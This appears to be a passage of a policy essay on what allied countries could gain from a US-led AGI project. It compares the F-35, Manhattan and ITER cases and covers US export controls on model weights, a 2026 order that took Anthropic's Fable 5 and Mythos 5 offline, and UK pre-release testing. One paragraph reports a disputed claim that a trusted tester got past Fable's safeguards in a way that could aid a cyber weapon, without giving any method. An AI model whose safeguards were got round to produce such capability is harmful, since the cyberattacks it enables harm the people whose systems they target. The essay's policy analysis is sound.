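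An ally in an AGI project might get a similar offer. The ally could adapt the model to its own laws and language in an American data centre, while the United States kept the weights and the training code. This would be good enough for most purposes and much better than an ordinary API, but it would depend on the United States letting the ally's engineers in.

Israel was not one of the F-35's eight development partners, but it negotiated the right to fit some of its own electronic systems to the jets it bought. An ally with unusual expertise, or unusually good relations with Washington, may therefore get terms that allies who paid more can't.

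#### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined the F-35 programme at the third level and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 of the parts. In July 2019 Turkey began receiving the Russian S-400 air defence system, and the United States removed Turkey from the programme within days. American officials said that an S-400 operating near F-35s could be used to learn how to detect them.

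The United States had already built some of Turkey's jets but did not deliver them, and the US Air Force later bought eight aircraft intended for Turkey. American officials expected moving the Turkish work to other suppliers to cost $500 million to $600 million. Turkey said it had paid about $1.4 billion, and in 2021 it was still asking for the money back.

A country that leaves ITER keeps its licences. By contrast, Turkey paid into the F-35 programme and made parts for it, but left with no aircraft. Turkish industry kept whatever it had learned about manufacturing, the one benefit the United States could not take back.

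Turkey's case would worry an ally like Japan less than it might seem to, because the United States had warned Turkey repeatedly about the Russian system and the other partners stayed in the programme. But the case shows that a partner can lose everything it has not yet received. Turkey might have done better if the jets had already been delivered, though it would have needed American spare parts and software updates to keep them flying. An AI model needs no spare parts, so an ally that already held the weights would be in a stronger position than Turkey would have been with the jets.

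### Why ITER turned out differently

For both the atomic bomb and the F-35, the most important work happened in the United States or under the control of an American company, so the Americans could carry on without a partner. Britain could not run the American uranium plants, and Turkey could not assemble an F-35 from the parts it made. ITER's Members, by contrast, depend on one another's factories.

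A US-led AGI project would be more like the Manhattan Project in this respect, with an American company training the model mostly in American data centres. Allies would be better protected if they kept control of some essential stage of the work.

Two cases are still weak evidence, and both involved weapons. The United States shared technology more freely in Intelsat, a civilian project. But recent American policy treats the most capable AI models as a security matter.

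### US export controls on weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mostly limited exports of chips, but it also put some model weights on the export control list for the first time. It controlled a model's weights if the developer kept them private and training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could generally receive such weights without a licence. Most other recipients would have needed one, and could expect a refusal.

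The rule would have removed the legal obstacle for an American company that wanted to send its weights to, say, a Japanese data centre, but it didn't oblige any company to share anything. It was still the closest the United States has come to a written policy on which countries it would trust with weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. The control category for model weights disappeared with the rule, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists only possibilities, such as worldwide licensing without tiers or separate deals with individual countries.

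In practice, two policies have filled the gap. One is a programme to promote exports of American AI. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that companies in the programme get faster export licensing, priority for federal credit and government help in winning foreign customers. The programme treats allies as buyers of American AI and gives them no part in developing it. The other is to restrict individual models by letter, which the administration first did in June 2026.

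### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it took the models offline for everyone (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The order made no exception for allies, so it treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese company.

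The two sides disagreed about the danger. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The Defense Department was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was about security.

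The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce can send a company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation, and had done this before for chips. Rozenshtein argues that weights fit export control law well because they are the technology itself. Remote use of a model is a harder case, since the weights never leave the company's servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of these laws.

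The law therefore gives an ally in an AGI project the least protection for what it would most want, the model weights. The United States would have a strong legal argument for blocking a transfer of weights and a more doubtful one for cutting off an API. But any court challenge would have come after Anthropic complied, so an ally whose hospitals relied on the API would have lost access that evening even if a court later ruled the cutoff unlawful.

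About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls, writing that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. According to Tech Policy Press, the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June, after a review, the department removed the remaining restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described American policy as volatile and said it undercut global AI safety and governance.

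The episode shows how quickly the government can act, and that its first order applied to friends and rivals alike. It doesn't show how the government would treat a paying partner, because nobody who lost access had been promised it in a treaty with the United States.

### An unpublished framework

The administration has also gained influence over when companies release new models. An executive order on 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order said that it created no licensing requirement. But on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a wider launch in early July.

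The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's announcement supports this claim.

The larger problem for allies is that they can't read the rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Under ITER, a Member can at least look up the article it thinks another Member has broken.

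### What allies can get today

People and companies in allied countries can use most leading American models as ordinary customers, through an app or an API. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, also tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, including their abilities in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks.

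In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the policy aimed to secure American systems first "because they're American companies". According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign partners as soon as possible.

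The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters repeated in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). American companies could again give Britain early access. The White House and the two companies had not commented. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners and has one of the world's best AI testing bodies, so other allies should probably expect less than it gets.

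| Form of access | What an ally can do with it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| App or API | Use the finished model | The company, or the US government through the company |
| Pre-release testing | Learn what a model can do and how dangerous it is | The same |
| Copy of a closed model's weights | Run the model in its own data centre | The company can refuse, and the US government can try to block the export |
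| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Nobody, once copies have spread |

Testing helps an ally's government prepare for a model that finds weaknesses in its computer systems. It doesn't teach the ally how to build the model, and the institute can do its work without Britain owning a copy. None of the accounts of Britain's access mentions the institute keeping a closed model's weights or having any right to them. Arrangements for secret military or intelligence work may be different.

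Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of open weights once they publish them. But companies choose which models to publish.

Allies have some influence as customers. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could switch it off. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to end the dispute with Anthropic quickly because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American industry. A government that wants to sell AI abroad has a reason to maintain foreign access, but that reason applies to all large customers, whether or not they helped pay for the technology.
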